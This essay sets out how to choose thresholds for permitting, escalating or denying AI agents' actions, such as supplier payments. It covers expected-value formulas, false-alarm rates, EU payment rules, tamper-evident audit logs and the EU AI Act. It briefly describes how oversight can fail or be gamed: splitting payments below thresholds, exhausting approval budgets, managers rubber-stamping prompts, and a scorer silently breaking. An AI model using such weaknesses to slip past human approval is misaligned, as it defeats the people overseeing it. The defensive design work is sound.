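The thresholds between permitting, asking and denying depend on how well people judge the requests they get. If the finance manager catches nearly every fraud, the company can ask for approval even on fairly dangerous payments. But asking a manager who approves almost everything is little better than permitting, so the company should then refuse dangerous payments. The company can calculate each threshold by comparing the expected value of the three choices, meaning their average result over many similar requests.

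### The value of permitting, asking and denying

The calculation has six inputs. The first four are illustrative values, and the last two are the rates that Hossain and colleagues measured with a conventional approval prompt.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the payment |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Probability that the request is harmful | 0.5%, because of the recent bank change |
| *L* | Loss if a harmful request goes through | 10,000 euros |
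| *b* | Benefit if a legitimate request goes through | 50 euros |
| *c* | Cost of asking | 2 euros |
| *m* | False approval rate | 55% |
| *r* | False refusal rate | 8.3% |

Allowing an honest supplier's 10,000 euro invoice to be paid has a benefit of only 50 euros, because the company owes the money either way. If the gateway refuses the payment, an employee has to make it by hand and the supplier may charge for the delay. Asking a manager for approval takes two minutes, which costs 2 euros at 60 euros an hour.

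Taking denial as the zero point, the three choices are worth:

permit = (1 − *p*)*b* − *pL*

ask = (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*b* − *pmL* − *c*

deny = 0

When the company asks the manager to approve a payment, it gets the benefit of a legitimate payment or suffers the loss from a fraudulent one only if the manager approves. It bears the cost of asking either way.

Asking is better than permitting when

*p*(1 − *m*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*rb* + *c*

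The left side is the loss that the manager can be expected to prevent. The right side is the benefit lost through wrong refusals, plus the cost of asking. Solving for *p* gives the permit threshold:

permit threshold = (*rb* + *c*) / ((1 − *m*)*L* + *rb*)

Asking is better than denying as long as its value is above zero, which gives the deny threshold:

deny threshold = ((1 − *r*)*b* − *c*) / ((1 − *r*)*b* + *mL*)

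For the payment, the permit threshold is 6.15 / 4,504.15, or about 0.14%, and the deny threshold is 43.85 / 5,545.85, or about 0.79%. The probability of fraud is 0.5%, which is between the two thresholds, so the company should ask for human approval.

### What a better approval screen changes

Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen lowered the false approval rate but raised the false refusal rate, and both rates go into the formulas.

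| | Conventional prompt | Consequence screen |
|---|---|---|
| False approval rate | 55.0% | 24.2% |
| False refusal rate | 8.3% | 14.2% |
| Permit threshold | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| Deny threshold | 0.79% | 1.66% |
| Value of asking about the payment | 16 euros | 29 euros |

The better screen widens the range of risk in which asking the manager is worthwhile, almost entirely at the upper end. The company can send the manager riskier payments because the manager approves fewer of the bad ones. The permit threshold hardly moves because the manager also wrongly refuses more legitimate payments, which offsets most of the gain.

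The payment happens to sit where asking helps most. At odds of 200 to 1, permitting it has an expected value of exactly zero, the same as denying it. In general, permitting and denying are equally good when *p* = *b* / (*b* + *L*), and the value of asking at that point is

(1 − *m* − *r*) × *bL* / (*b* + *L*) − *c*

If this is negative, asking the manager is not worthwhile at any probability, so the company needs only one threshold. The term 1 − *m* − *r* measures how well the manager tells harmful requests from legitimate ones. It is 0 for a manager who approves everything or decides by tossing a coin.

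These thresholds should not go straight into a live system, because half the requests in the study were harmful. People who see one fraud in hundreds of payments may well approve more of the frauds and refuse fewer of the honest payments. If the false approval rate were 86.4%, as it was among the paid testers who each saw a single dangerous command, and the false refusal rate stayed at 8.3%, asking would be worthwhile only at a fraud risk between 0.45% and 0.50%. The payment would still fall within that range, but asking would gain the company less than one euro. At a false approval rate of 95%, which the testers reached late in their sessions, asking would not be worthwhile at any fraud risk.

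The samples are also small. Even if all 120 decisions about harmful requests on the consequence screen were independent, the 95% interval for the false approval rate would run from about 17% to 33%. That uncertainty alone puts the deny threshold anywhere between 1.2% and 2.3%.

A phone call to the supplier could help more than a better approval screen. Suppose it takes ten minutes and costs 10 euros, but cuts the false approval rate to 5% and the false refusal rate to 2%. Asking is then worthwhile when the risk is between 0.12% and 7.1%, and asking about the payment is worth about 36 euros. These figures are guesses, but a company can afford to spend several times as much on each question if the answers become much more reliable.

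### Thresholds in euros

The permit and deny thresholds above are probabilities, and they apply only to a loss of 10,000 euros. For a payment of 1,000 euros they would be about ten times as high. It is often easier to set the thresholds for the expected loss, *pL*, which is the risk score in its classic form. When the possible loss is much larger than the benefit, they become approximately

permit threshold = (*rb* + *c*) / (1 − *m*)

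deny threshold = ((1 − *r*)*b* − *c*) / *m*

With the conventional prompt, the company should ask for human approval when the expected loss is between about 14 and 80 euros, whatever the size of the invoice. The suspicious payment is in this range, with an expected loss of about 50 euros.

A fraudster can do the same calculation. If a change of bank details puts the probability of fraud at 0.5%, any invoice below about 2,700 euros goes through without human approval. Four invoices for 2,500 euros each would bring in the whole 10,000, so the company still needs the limits on running totals described earlier.

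### Why most prompts are false alarms

Suppose that a company's agents make 1,000 requests a day and that one of them is harmful. The scorer escalates 90% of harmful requests and 2% of legitimate ones. On an average day:

- harmful requests escalated = 1 × 90% = 0.9
- legitimate requests escalated = 999 × 2% = about 20
- share of prompts that concern real harm = 0.9 / 20.9 = about 4%

The scorer classifies 98% of requests correctly, but about 96% of its approval prompts are for harmless requests. Legitimate requests are so much more common than harmful ones that even a small error rate among them produces most of the prompts, which is known as the base-rate problem.

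Even if the scorer caught every harmful request, the share of prompts that involve one would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Halving the false alarms would raise it to 8.3%. For half the prompts to involve harmful requests, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate to 0.09%, about a twentieth of its original level.

The prompts can still be worth sending even if twenty out of twenty-one are for harmless requests. If a harmful request costs 1,000 euros on average and the other values stay the same, asking for approval is worthwhile when the probability that the request is harmful is between 1.4% and 7.4%. The average prompt, at about 4.8%, is within that range.

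Harmful requests get through when the scorer misses them or the manager approves them by mistake, so a vendor's advertised 90% detection rate covers only the scorer's part. In this example, the scorer lets 10% of harmful requests through without asking the manager. With the conventional prompt, people approve 55% of the remaining 90%, so nearly 60% of harmful requests go through. The consequence screen would cut this to about 32%.

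The 2 euros cover only the manager's time, but a further prompt may also make the manager less careful with the others. In Anthropic's test, refusals fell from 17% to 5% over 50 or more prompts, roughly a quarter of a percentage point per prompt. If fatigue caused the entire decline, and the manager faced 0.9 harmful requests a day at 1,000 euros each, one more prompt would add up to about 2 euros of expected loss, bringing the cost of asking closer to 4 euros. This is a rough upper estimate, because part of the decline probably had other causes.

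### A budget of prompts

A company may prefer to start from the number of prompts its managers can answer properly. To set a budget of five prompts a day, it could score the past 30 days of requests, sort them from highest to lowest, and set the permit threshold at the score of the 150th. The table shows what four such thresholds might do in the example of 1,000 requests a day. The detection and false alarm rates are made up, but with any real scorer, a threshold that raises the detection rate also raises the false alarm rate.

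| Legitimate requests escalated | Harmful requests escalated | Prompts a day | Prompts that concern real harm | Harmful requests missed in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 51 | 1.9% | 5 |
| 2% | 90% | 21 | 4.3% | 10 |
| 0.9% | 75% | 10 | 7.7% | 25 |
| 0.4% | 60% | 5 | 13% | 40 |

With five prompts a day, about one in eight of the requests the manager sees is harmful, so the prompts are far easier to take seriously than at one in fifty. But two harmful requests every five days now pass without anyone seeing them.

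This is an improvement only if the manager judges a short list much better than a long one. At 21 prompts a day and a false approval rate of 55%, about 60% of harmful requests go through. At five prompts a day, 40% go through without the manager seeing them, so the false approval rate for the rest would have to fall to about 32% to keep the total at about 60%. No study has measured such an effect, and Yan's experiment found no benefit from fewer prompts.

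The company can also use the expected-value formula to check whether its prompt budget is too tight. If it moves from five prompts a day to ten, about 3% of the extra prompts concern real harm. After allowing for wrong answers, each extra prompt is worth about 9 euros and takes 2 euros of the manager's time, so the company should find a second reviewer. If it moves from 21 prompts to 51, fewer than one in 500 of the extra prompts is harmful, and they aren't worth sending at any realistic cost.

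A system with a limited budget of approval prompts should rank requests by the value of asking, not by the probability of loss alone. It should prompt for a 0.5% chance of losing 10,000 euros before a 5% chance of losing 200 euros, because the expected loss is five times as large.

The threshold has to be set before the day begins, because requests arrive one at a time and nobody knows in advance which five will be the day's riskiest. The number of prompts will therefore vary, so the budget has to be an average rather than an exact daily quota. If escalations were independent, a system that averages five a day would send ten or more on about one day in thirty. An attack would trigger many more at once. Requests over the limit should still wait in the manager's list, because otherwise an attacker could get a payment through by first using up the budget.

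### What the score has to mean

The formulas take a probability as input, but few risk scores are probabilities. The Agent Control Protocol, for example, escalates requests that score from 40 to 69 on a scale of 0 to 100, but a score of 55 doesn't mean a 55% chance of harm. Entering it as 55% would result in a denial, because the deny threshold for the payment is 0.79%. A request with a score of 1 would also be denied, because 1% is still above the threshold.

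With a calibrated scorer, about one in 200 of the payments rated at 0.5% would turn out to be fraudulent. A points score can still be useful if a higher score means more risk, but the company first has to translate it. The simplest method is to group past requests by score and count the harmful ones, as in this invented record of payments with a possible loss of 10,000 euros each:

| Score | Payments | Harmful | Measured probability | Best choice with the conventional prompt |
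|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 49 | 20,000 | 10 | 0.05% | Permit |
| 50 to 59 | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% | Ask |
| 60 to 69 | 500 | 10 | 2% | Deny |

The protocol's default settings would escalate all 24,500 payments. After calibration, the company would ask about 4,000 of them.

This takes a lot of data. The middle row has 20 harmful payments, which gives a 95% interval for the probability of about 0.3% to 0.8%, and asking is the best choice across nearly all of that range. With a tenth of the data, 2 harmful payments in 400, the interval would run from 0.06% to 1.8%, and the company could justify permitting, asking or denying. Fitting a smooth curve to all the scores makes better use of a few cases than separating them into groups, but it can't make up for missing cases. If the company missed some of the frauds, the measured probabilities are also too low.

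An average can combine two groups with very different probabilities of fraud. Suppose the 4,000 payments in the middle row include 800 to recently changed accounts, 16 of them fraudulent, and 3,200 to old accounts, 4 of them fraudulent. The probability of fraud is 2% for payments to the changed accounts and 0.125% for payments to the old ones. The row is correctly calibrated at 0.5% overall, but the company should deny the payments to changed accounts and permit the others, instead of asking for human approval of all 4,000.

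Calibration alone doesn't make a scorer good. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, a scorer that gives every payment a fraud probability of 0.01% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Hossain and colleagues used it for their volunteers' confidence, which scored 0.210 with the conventional prompt and 0.143 with the consequence screen. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The score suits a study in which half the requests are harmful, but it is misleading when harm is rare. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, a scorer that rates every payment as completely safe gets a nearly perfect 0.0001.

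### Different actions, different thresholds

Loss and benefit vary widely between an agent's actions, so one pair of probability thresholds can't suit them all. The table applies the formulas to three actions, using the conventional prompt's error rates and a cost of 2 euros per question. The benefits and losses are illustrative.

| Action | Benefit | Loss | When to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post a message in an internal channel | 5 euros | 100 euros | Never |
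| Pay a supplier | 50 euros | 10,000 euros | Between 0.14% and 0.79% |
| Delete a customer database | 200 euros | 1,000,000 euros | Between 0.004% and 0.033% |

Asking a person to approve the internal message costs 2 euros, which is more than asking can save. The company should therefore permit the message if the probability of harm is below about 4.8% and block it otherwise. Many low-value actions also aren't worth asking about, and a system that sends a person every "medium risk" request wastes most of its prompts on them.

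The error rates can also differ by action. A manager who knows the suppliers may judge payments well but not know whether a firewall change is safe. Ideally, each type of action would have its own measured error rates and a reviewer who understands the action.

The method fails for the database. To apply the database's permit threshold, the scorer has to distinguish a risk of one in 20,000 from one in 30,000. At a rate of one in 24,000, the company would need to observe about 240,000 deletions to see ten harmful ones. No company has such a record, so a score reported with this precision isn't reliable.

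Expected value is also a poor guide to losses that a company can't survive. The formula treats one loss of a million euros as equal to a thousand losses of 1,000 euros, but the single large loss may put the company out of business when the smaller ones wouldn't.

Irreversible actions therefore need hard limits that apply whatever the score. A company could forbid its agents to delete production databases, or cap every payment at a fixed amount. A component that the agent can't influence must enforce these limits. South and colleagues compare two ways to keep a travel agent within its budget. The user can put the card details in the model's prompt and tell it to respect the budget, but this works only if the model behaves reliably and resists manipulation. Alternatively, a booking service can store the card and enforce the spending limit.

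Making an action reversible is often better than forbidding it. If a deleted database remains recoverable for 30 days, the loss from a wrong deletion might fall from €1 million to €1,000. Asking for approval would then be worthwhile only when the probability that the deletion is wrong is between about 4% and 25%, and the agent could carry out routine deletions without asking. Delaying first payments to new accounts would work similarly if someone checks them during the delay.

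### Thresholds tied to measured fraud

European banks have set thresholds of this kind since 2019. When a customer pays online, the bank must normally apply strong customer authentication, which requires at least two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets banks skip this for low-risk payments under an exemption called transaction risk analysis. Skipping the authentication corresponds to permitting an agent's request without a prompt.

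Article 18 sets three conditions, and a payment has to meet them all:

1. The bank's fraud rate for that type of payment is no higher than a reference rate.
2. The amount is no higher than the limit that goes with that reference rate.
3. A real-time analysis has found none of six warning signs: unusual spending or behaviour, unusual information about the device or software, malware, a known fraud scenario, an abnormal location of the payer, or a high-risk location of the payee.

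The bank must also combine the customer's payment history and other factors into a risk score for each payment. The regulation gives no formula for that score. It controls the results instead, through reference rates that get stricter as the amount rises. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets them as follows:

| Payments up to | Reference fraud rate, cards | Reference fraud rate, credit transfers |
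|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| 250 euros | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 500 euros | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The 10,000 euro payment is twenty times too large to qualify, although the exemption for business payment systems may still cover it.

Under Article 19, the fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type over 90 days. A bank with 200 million euros of remote credit transfers in that period can exempt transfers of up to 500 euros if fraud is at most 10,000 euros. With 15,000 euros of fraud, it could exempt only transfers of up to 250 euros, and with more than 30,000 euros, it couldn't exempt any. Fraud counts even if the bank later recovers the money or the customer authenticated the payment, so asking customers to authenticate lowers the rate only if it stops fraud.

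Under Article 20, a bank whose fraud rate exceeds the reference rate must report this to the authorities immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. If the rate for an amount band stays above the reference for two consecutive quarters, the bank must stop using the exemption in that band. It may start again after one quarter at or below the reference rate, once it has notified the authorities and given them evidence. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has confirmed that only the provider applying the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate.

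A company could run its agents on the same principle. It would raise the amount an agent may pay without human approval while measured losses stayed low, and lower it when losses increased. This corrects for a bad risk score even if nobody can explain why the score is bad, and nobody has to estimate the benefit of a payment or the burden of an approval request.

Most companies transfer too little money for this fraud rate to be a useful measure. One fraud of 10,000 euros uses up the whole allowance on 200 million euros of transfers, so for most companies the measured rate would be zero for years and then far too high. Two quarters is also a long time to wait when an agent can make hundreds of payments in an hour. A company would do better to count attempted frauds and near misses as well as losses, and to suspend unattended payments after the first serious case.

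The EU is preparing to replace these rules, but the 2018 figures still apply. The Council of the EU (2026) published the compromise text of a new Payment Services Regulation in April. It leaves the EBA to design the exemptions based on fraud risk, the amount or recurrence of the payment, the payment channel, or whether the payer is a consumer. Under this text, a bank could always insist on authentication where it saw a risk. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reported that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 and that Parliament had yet to hold its second reading.

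The new text would also change who bears the loss. The payer's bank would have to refund a payment if it could not give the payer evidence that both banks had monitored the payment, unless the payer had acted fraudulently. Berryman (2026), in *The monitoring you have to prove*, points out that this refund would not depend on whether the payer had authorised the payment. In the formula, a likely refund lowers *L* for the company and raises it for the bank, so the two could reasonably set different thresholds for the same payment.

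### Are the losses too uncertain to calculate?

Many security teams would object that nobody knows these quantities for AI agents. Banks have decades of payment fraud records, but an agent that reconfigures servers may cause a kind of damage that has never occurred before. A threshold of 0.14% looks like a measurement, but it comes from three guesses and two rates from a small study. These teams would have the company choose a sensible fixed limit instead of calculating one.

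The objection is right about the precision, but a fixed limit also rests on guesses. For example, a company might ask for approval of every payment above 5,000 euros. With the values used here, that limit is best only if about one payment in 370 is fraudulent. At the earlier illustrative rate of one in 10,000, and with no other warning sign, asking would cost more than it saves for payments below about 137,000 euros. The company may have good reasons for the lower limit, such as expecting a fraud to lead to further losses or wanting its staff to stay in practice. But the rule doesn't include those reasons, so nobody can check them or notice when they no longer hold.

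The company can test how much uncertainty in its stated values matters by changing one value at a time. With the conventional prompt, asking remains the best choice for the suspicious payment if the loss is between about 2,700 and 15,900 euros, or if the benefit is between about 32 and 247 euros, so rough estimates are good enough. For the customer database, each of the three choices is best under some plausible estimate of the probability. The calculation therefore can't decide between them, and the company should fall back on a hard limit.

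People can also manipulate the calculation to get the answer they want. A department that is tired of prompts could raise its permit threshold for 10,000 euro payments from 0.14% to 1%, and the suspicious payment would go through without a manager seeing it. But to justify the 1% threshold with the formula, the department would have to state in writing that interrupting a manager for two minutes costs the company 41 euros.

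## Auditing the decisions and the thresholds

A written justification for a threshold is useful only if someone later compares it with what happened. Suppose the finance manager approves the 10,000 euro payment on 4 December, the gateway releases the money, and three weeks later Northgate Paper asks why its invoice hasn't been paid. The company then has to check whether each decision followed the policy. If one didn't, the company has to fix whatever caused that, but if they all did, the policy allowed the fraud and the company has to review whether its thresholds were right.

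### The record of one payment

To reconstruct the decision, an auditor needs the values that each component used at the time. The identifiers and version numbers below are illustrative.

| Stage | What to record | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent, the user it acts for, and the call with all its arguments | The accounts-payable agent, for the clerk: 10,000 euros to Northgate Paper's new account |
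| Score | The score, and each input with its source | 0.5%; account changed on 3 December, from the supplier register |
| Versions | The agent's model, the scorer and the policy | Model 12, scorer 4, policy 31 |
| Thresholds | The values in force | Permit below 0.14%, deny above 0.79% |
| First evaluation | Its identifier, time and result | `eval-6021`, 09:30, approval required |
| Prompt | The `auth_req_id` and the text on the phone | The amount, payee, account and date of the change |
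| Answer | The approver, the strength of the login, the answer and the response time | Finance manager, fingerprint, approved at 09:33 after 25 seconds |
| Second evaluation | Its identifier and result, and the approval it used | `eval-6044`, 09:33, permitted |
| Execution | The call that the gateway forwarded and the bank's reference | The same amount and account, `pay-9034` |

With this record, the auditor can recalculate the score, compare it with the thresholds, check that the manager was eligible to approve, and confirm that the executed payment matches the approved one. Software can do this for every request, because the checks only apply fixed rules to stored values. If the score came from a language model, recalculating it may give a different result, so the company should store the model's answer and check only how the decision point used it.

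Current guidance covers part of this list. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging the agent, the user, the action, the decision with its reason, the policy version and any authorization details. It leaves out the risk score, the approver's screen and the response time. McGuinness requires an approval record that identifies the request, the requester and the period of validity, but the record need not name the approver.

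Only the phone app can supply two of the missing items: which details it displayed and when the manager opened the prompt. The access request service sent its request at 09:30 and got an answer at 09:33, so without the app's data the manager would appear to have considered the request for three minutes instead of 25 seconds.

### From the denial to the bank statement

Several systems hold pieces of this record, and shared identifiers connect them:

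1. The decision point refuses the payment and returns the evaluation identifier `eval-6021`.
2. The gateway includes this identifier in its access request, and the access request service stores it with the new task.
3. The service sends the CIBA request and stores the `auth_req_id` with the same task.
4. After the manager approves, the service creates an approval identifier and stores it with the task and with `eval-6021`.
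5. The gateway presents the approval to the decision point, which logs it under a new evaluation identifier, `eval-6044`.
6. The gateway sends the payment and stores the bank's reference with `eval-6044`.

An auditor can now start from a line on the bank statement and work back to the original denial. McGuinness recommends the link in step 4 so that auditors can reconstruct the full sequence. The company has to build the links in steps 3 and 6 itself, because CIBA Core defines no field for an evaluation identifier and the approval profile doesn't cover execution.

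The profile also lets a decision point reuse an evaluation identifier after the period for requesting approval ends, ten minutes in the example. Reuse is safe for the protocol, but it would confuse an auditor who found two payments under one identifier. The company should never reuse an identifier, and it should issue identifiers for permitted requests too.

The Coalition for Secure AI adds a `correlation_id` shared by all events in one workflow, including those of other agents. The auditor could use it to find the mail agent that passed on the criminal's account number. It can't replace the chain above, because one workflow may contain forty payments and the auditor has to know which of them the manager approved.

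Such complete records are still unusual. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

### How a log reveals changes

An employee who helped the fraudster might try to alter the record, but a hash chain makes changes detectable. Each log entry contains a hash of the previous entry, so if someone changes the account number in entry 500, that entry no longer matches the hash in entry 501. The employee could recalculate all the later hashes, but if the company sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every day, the new hashes won't match the auditor's copies.

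A digital signature on each entry shows which component wrote it. Signatures alone don't reveal a deleted entry, but chaining the entries does. Append-only storage blocks changes and deletions, even by most administrators.

These methods protect an entry only after a component has written it. They can't show that the entry was true, or that the gateway logged every payment. The bank statement is an independent check, because every payment the agent made should match exactly one log entry with the same amount and account.

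The full record also creates a privacy risk, because it contains suppliers' bank details, possibly parts of their emails, and when the manager was working and how quickly they answered. McGuinness advises companies to keep approval records only as long as business, security and legal needs require. Deleting an entry would break a hash chain, so personal data should sit in a separate store, with only a hash of it in the chain. The hash should also cover a random value stored with the data, because otherwise someone could recover an account number by hashing likely candidates. The company can then delete the data and the random value without breaking the chain.

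### Errors below the permit threshold

A perfect record of each decision doesn't show that the thresholds are right. If the scorer gives a fraudulent payment a 0.05% probability of fraud, the decision point permits it, nobody reviews it, and its record looks like a legitimate payment's. Some of these errors surface when an unpaid supplier complains. But no supplier complains if the invoice came from an invented one, and if an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, there may never be a complaint.

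The direct remedy is to review a random sample of permitted requests. The agent must not be able to predict which requests will be reviewed, and the reviewer should judge each one without seeing its score. For a payment, a proper review includes a phone call to the supplier.

If the true share of harmful requests is *p*, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*)

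This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so a clean sample gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*. After 300 reviews without a harmful request, the company can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1%. The permit threshold for the 10,000 euro payment was 0.14% (0.137% before rounding), so confirming a rate below it takes about 3 / 0.00137, or 2,200, clean reviews. At ten minutes and 10 euros each, they would take over 360 hours and cost 22,000 euros.

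That number is correct only if reviewers recognize every fraud. If they missed 55%, as the volunteers did with the conventional prompt, the company would need about 4,900 clean reviews for the same assurance.

Finding one fraud doesn't prove that the rate is too high. If the true rate were 0.05%, well below the threshold, two out of three samples of 2,200 would contain at least one fraud. The upper bound on the rate after a single fraud is about 4.7/*n*, so a company that plans for one needs about 3,500 reviews.

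A low average fraud rate can also hide a bad threshold. Most permitted payments may carry almost no risk, while those just below the threshold are fraudulent far more often than their scores suggest. The company should therefore review a larger share of requests near the threshold and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If it reviews one in five payments near the threshold and one in a hundred elsewhere, each fraud it finds near the threshold counts as about five, and each one elsewhere as about a hundred. Confirming the 0.14% rate just for payments near the threshold would still take about 2,200 reviews of those payments. With 100 such payments a month, the company would need almost two years even if it reviewed them all.

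### Replaying requests and planting tests

Replaying stored requests with different thresholds takes much less effort. The company counts how many requests it would have permitted, escalated or denied. In the earlier made-up example of 24,500 payments, lowering the permit threshold from a score of 50 to 40 would have sent managers another 20,000 payments, of which 10 were harmful.

Testing a new threshold requires only the old scores, but testing a new formula requires the original inputs. If the replay used today's supplier register, which may already mark the criminal's account as fraudulent, the new formula would appear to detect a fraud it would have missed at the time. If the score counts earlier denials, however, even a new threshold requires the replay to process all requests in order and recompute the counts, because the threshold changes which requests are denied.

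Even a careful replay can't show whether a manager would have approved a request they never received, what the agent would have done after a refusal, or whether an unreviewed payment was fraudulent.

Planted requests fill part of this gap. A security team could create a fictitious supplier, change its bank details and send an invoice. This tests the scorer and the manager together, and the team knows the right answer. The gateway must stop the payment at the last step even if everyone approves it. The scorer and the manager must not see the label that marks the request as a test, and the test should not count towards the agent's history or the fraud statistics.

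With few tests, the team can estimate the false approval rate only roughly. If managers approve 12 of 30 planted frauds, the measured rate is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 59%. At one test a month, a single manager would take two and a half years to answer 30. More frequent tests would give results sooner but make fraud more common among the prompts, which may make the manager more alert. The tests also cover only the kinds of fraud the team thought of.

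### Warning signs

Some problems show up in routine statistics long before a sample is large enough to reveal them. The company should calculate these statistics separately for each type of action and each approver, since an overall average can hide one manager who approves everything.

An approval rate near 100% is ambiguous because nearly all escalated payments are legitimate. Planted requests can show whether the manager reads the prompts. A high approval rate may also mean the permit threshold is too low and most prompts are unnecessary.

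Answers within seconds are more informative. The 25 seconds in the example were enough to read the prompt but not to phone Northgate Paper, so nobody checked the new account unless the manager had called beforehand. The company should be careful about setting a minimum response time, though, because a manager can satisfy it by waiting before tapping "approve".

Many expired prompts may mean that the manager is away, that notifications aren't arriving, or that the manager is getting too many prompts. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that CIBA cannot scale to the pace of autonomous agents. Risk-based escalation is meant to avoid this problem, so a rising share of expired prompts suggests that it still sends people too many requests.

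If no request ever reaches a threshold, either the requests are all low-risk or the scorer may have stopped working. The Agent Control Protocol includes a measure of how often requests reach its boundary to help detect such failures. Suppose a software update removes the date of the last bank change from the gateway's query, and the scorer treats a missing date as "no recent change". Every payment then gets a low score and the managers stop receiving prompts, which they may see as an improvement. Submitting a test payment with a recent bank change would reveal the fault, because it should trigger a prompt but wouldn't.

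Scores can also drift after an update to the scorer or the agent's model. If a scorer normally escalates 20 of 1,000 requests a day, it will escalate 30 or more by chance on about one day in fifty. But a week with 210 escalations instead of the usual 140 almost certainly has another cause. To find it, the company can run the same stored requests through the old and new scorers. If the scores match, the agent's requests or its suppliers have changed.

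### Who may change a threshold

Shajari argues that an agent should not automatically keep its authority when its model, prompt, tools or memory changes, because the evidence behind that authority may be genuine but no longer apply to the changed agent. The same is true of the evidence behind a threshold. A year of payments by the old model may not reflect the new model's error rates, so an update should trigger a new check of those rates even if nobody has proposed changing the threshold.

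The managers who answer the prompts and the department that the prompts delay should be able to propose a change but not make one. The agent should have no write access to the policy, and neither should any coding agent that works on the company's other software. A risk owner outside the department could decide on each change, with a second person's approval, in these steps:

1. The proposer states the new value, the reason, and the expected effect on prompts and losses.
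2. The security team replays recent requests with the new value.
3. The decision point calculates what it would decide under the new value for two weeks while the old value stays in force, and the team examines the differences.
4. The risk owner and the second person approve the change, and the policy gets a new version number.
5. The new value applies first to small payments, then to larger ones.
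6. If losses or prompts exceed a limit set in advance, the decision point returns to the previous version.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends keeping policies in a version-controlled store so that people can retrieve the version in force at any given time. They can then quickly restore an old threshold, but this doesn't bring back money the agent has already sent, so raising a threshold needs more caution than lowering it. A company might let one person on duty lower the permit threshold during an attack and require two people to raise it again. Even in an emergency, lowering it could send managers hundreds of extra prompts when they most need to concentrate.

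### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's duties on logging and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring of individuals and law enforcement. AI can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component under the product laws listed in Annex I. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices fits neither category, so the duties below probably don't apply to the example. They could apply to an agent that screens job applicants. An AI system that rated managers by their approvals and response times might also qualify, because Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

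The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
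- Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and an employer must inform affected workers before using the system at work.

Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, which allows for risk-based escalation. But a company whose managers approve nearly every planted fraud would find it hard to argue that their oversight is effective.

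Six months of logs also contain too little data to audit the thresholds. At ten prompts a month, with one in 200 of them fraudulent, the logs would contain 60 prompts and probably no fraud.

Article 12 doesn't specify whether the logs must cover the approver's side. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough, because many failures come from the way people delegate work and exercise oversight. This is a good reason to record the approval prompt and the response time, but a less convincing reading of the law. Article 12 explicitly requires logs to identify the people who verify results, but only for remote biometric identification, which suggests that legislators did not intend the same detail for every system.

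*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties in July, so guides that give August 2026 as the starting date are outdated.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
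| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change |

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules, but no such standard yet exists for logging or human oversight.

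### Work at NIST

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a concept paper written for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of the US agency NIST that builds reference designs from commercially available products. It proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. NIST (2026) asked for comments on auditing and non-repudiation, among other topics. Non-repudiation means having evidence that prevents someone from later denying what they did. In the example, the signed ID token is good evidence that the manager authenticated, but it doesn't prove what the phone displayed.

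The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description that still calls the demonstration project "planned". The project's web page, the NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. Otsuka and colleagues found the paper useful for orientation but noted that it has no implementation guidance, so companies can't yet derive an audit format from it.
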